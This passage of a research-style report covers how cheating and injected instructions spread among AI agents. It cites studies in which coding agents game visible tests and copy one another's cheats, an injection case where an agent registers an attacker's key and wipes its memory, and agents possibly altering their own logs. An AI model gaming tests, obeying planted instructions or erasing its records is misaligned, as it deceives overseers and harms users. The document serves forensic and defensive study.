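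Vaid avoided this difficulty in a later experiment by writing the record of teammates' work himself. With the same model, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% cheated when it contained one. Exposure therefore accounted for only (96 − 44)/96, or 54%, of the cheating among agents shown an accepted cheat. For an older model, GPT-4.1, the rates were 9% and 86%, so exposure accounted for 90%.

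Agents sometimes cheated before there was anything to read from other agents, and their instructions were one reason. In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated, which Vaid traced to a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. In his comparison, 30 of 68 agents given that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents not given it. Every agent on the team had received the sentence, so an investigator might miss this cause by looking for one agent that started the cheating.

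Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbors. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But some cheated before any neighbor had, possibly because they had seen honest teammates fail. In a follow-up experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

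Agents' notes were a poor guide to how seeing an accepted cheat influenced later behavior. Agents that had seen one cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record.

### Cheats with a recognizable source

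Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used two source agents that each cheated mainly in one recognizable way. Other agents read programs that one of these sources had written for different tasks, then wrote their own. A submission counted as a cheat only if it contained a known method, passed the ordinary grader and failed a stricter one. These were the rates after reading ten programs:

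| Model that read the programs | Cheated after reading source 1 | Cheated after reading source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Source agents that had skipped part of the training passed on almost no cheating, which suggests the readers seldom used these methods on their own. A particular way of cheating can therefore show which source an agent learned from, as a planted error would, even if none of the code matches. The cheats also passed from plans in ordinary language into programs, which would share little wording with the plans.

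Hu and her colleagues then removed the sources and had new agents learn from one another in a chain. On the full set of tasks, genuine solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, where genuine solutions were scarce, cheating continued in several chains, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it became more common. The agents' justifications for the cheat also became more frequent and persuasive. An investigator could look for inherited phrases in those justifications, but would first need to know how often the model produces the same justifications without having read them.

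### Tracing an action through the logs

Logs can link an action to its cause even when they share no wording. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone plants an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as a webpage or email.

In one example, a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a repository. The download page contains a malicious instruction. The agent completes the task but also registers an attacker's access key and clears its own memory. An auditor notices only the cleared memory. Following data from one action to the next wouldn't reveal the rest, because clearing the memory uses no data from the earlier steps.

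AgentTracer starts with the harmful action and a log of the agent's requests, reasoning, actions and results. It then works backward:

1. It finds the last user request before the harmful action and sets aside the rest of the log.
2. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to identify the page, email or file that led to each successful action, and connects them in a diagram.
3. It works out what the user's request allowed. It marks any action that was of the wrong kind, had the wrong target or broke a condition.
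4. It follows the marked actions back from the harmful one. If they lead to material from outside, it reports that material as the source.

Yao and his colleagues tested the software on 600 successful attacks, mixed in with logs of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary actions. It found the exact line where the malicious text entered the log in 94.17% of cases. On average, about 94% of the actions it flagged were part of the attack, and it flagged about 90% of the attack's actions.

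In a test on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the right line in 94%, the best of five other tracing methods in 76%, and Codex, a general-purpose agent that read the logs directly, in 70%. AgentTracer's advantage depends partly on the agents' reasoning. When the researchers connected actions by their order in time instead, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% on another set of attacks.

The method assumes that nobody has altered the log. It also assumes that the recorded reasoning reflects why the agent acted, which isn't always true. It traces an agent's action only to something that agent read, so if the source is another agent's message, the investigator has to repeat the process with the sender's log.

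Errors would accumulate over several hops. If each hop had a 94% chance of being traced correctly, and errors were independent, a five-hop path would be entirely correct 73% of the time and a ten-hop path 54%. The researchers also tested the method on 45 attacks in which an instruction stayed in storage from one session to the next, and accuracy was a little over 85%. At 85% per hop, the figures would be 44% and 20%. The trial was too small to show how well the method works on long chains.

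### Logs compared with text

When the logs are complete, text comparison only supplements them. If they show that forty agents opened the same document before repeating its harmful sentence, a family tree adds nothing. Comparing the wording still helps when an agent has read several versions. If only one version gives the deadline as Thursday and the agent repeats "Thursday", that version is the likely source.

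Occasional gaps in the record matter more as a chain gets longer. If the record of each hop survives 90% of the time, and losses are independent, only about 35% of ten-hop paths will have a complete record. An unusual change to the text that appears on both sides of a gap can show that the two parts of a path are connected, but not which agents came between them.

False logs are easier to detect when copies exist in several places. An agent that alters its own transcript may not be able to alter the message board or the transcripts of everyone who read its messages. The text can also cast doubt on a logged time. Suppose one agent's log shows it writing "Thursday" at 9:00, but every other copy has "Friday" until a different agent writes "Thursday" at 11:00. Either the 9:00 timestamp is wrong, the second agent got the change from the first, or both made it independently. The second agent's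 reading history may show which.

When an instruction passes between companies, each company can trace it only in its own logs, so matching text may be the only link between those logs. In the wiki case, the evidence is split between the public, which has the posts, and OpenAI, which has the reasoning.

Companies that don't want to reveal private messages could compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text. But changing one character produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes would find only exact copies. MinHash, the method for finding near-duplicates, would also match texts with small changes but would reveal more about the messages. The companies' clocks would also have to agree. If they were 15 minutes apart, the wiki agent that reported using a tip could appear to have done so before the other agent posted it.

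Nobody seems to have published a family tree of an instruction that agents passed on in a real incident. *TerraLingua* (2026) comes closest by presenting branching histories of texts written by agents in a simulated world. The agents have limited lifespans, but their texts remain for others to read and modify. The simulation keeps logs, and its data are public, so researchers could test how much of those histories they can recover from the wording alone.

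### A procedure for an investigator

Suppose again that forty agents are sending passwords to an outside address. After blocking the address, an investigator could take these steps in order.

1. **Save the evidence.** Copy the messages, files, notes, logs and version histories before anyone cleans up, starting with records that the agents couldn't alter. Stop if the agents could have altered everything that survives. Later steps may suggest an origin, but they can't prove one.

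2. **Decide what spread.** Search for the exact sentence, then for reworded versions, and then for agents that behaved the same way without any matching text. Stop if only the behavior matches, because a text tree would have nothing to work with. Compare exposed and unexposed agents instead, as Vaid did.

3. **Look for a common source.** Check whether the agents had the same document, instructions or stored notes. Stop if each of them read the sentence there first and none had received it from another agent. Remove the source and find out who wrote it.

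4. **Test for independent repetition.** Run the same model many times with the same task and settings but without the suspect text. Stop if the sentence appears about as often as it did among the forty agents. The model, the task or the instructions are probably responsible.

5. **Follow the logs backward.** For each agent, find the first time it wrote the sentence and check everything it had read by then. Repeat this with whichever agent sent the sentence. Stop at an outside document, a person, or an agent that wrote the sentence before reading it anywhere. If a record is missing, use the next step for that gap only.

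6. **Compare the wording across the gaps.** Leave out features that the model also produces in the unexposed runs, then build the tree with at least two methods. Stop if the copies are identical or the methods disagree about the copies in question. In either case, the wording can't show which agent came first.

7. **Find the direction.** Use dates from systems outside the agents' control, along with changes that are hard to reverse, to place the root. Stop if several positions fit equally well, and report all of them.

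8. **Try to clear the suspect.** Look for a false log entry, a borrowed name or a missing agent that could have supplied the sentence. If possible, rerun the agents in a test system without the suspected source. Stop if the sentence still appears or if a missing agent would explain the evidence equally well. The investigator has then found the earliest known copy, which may not be the origin.
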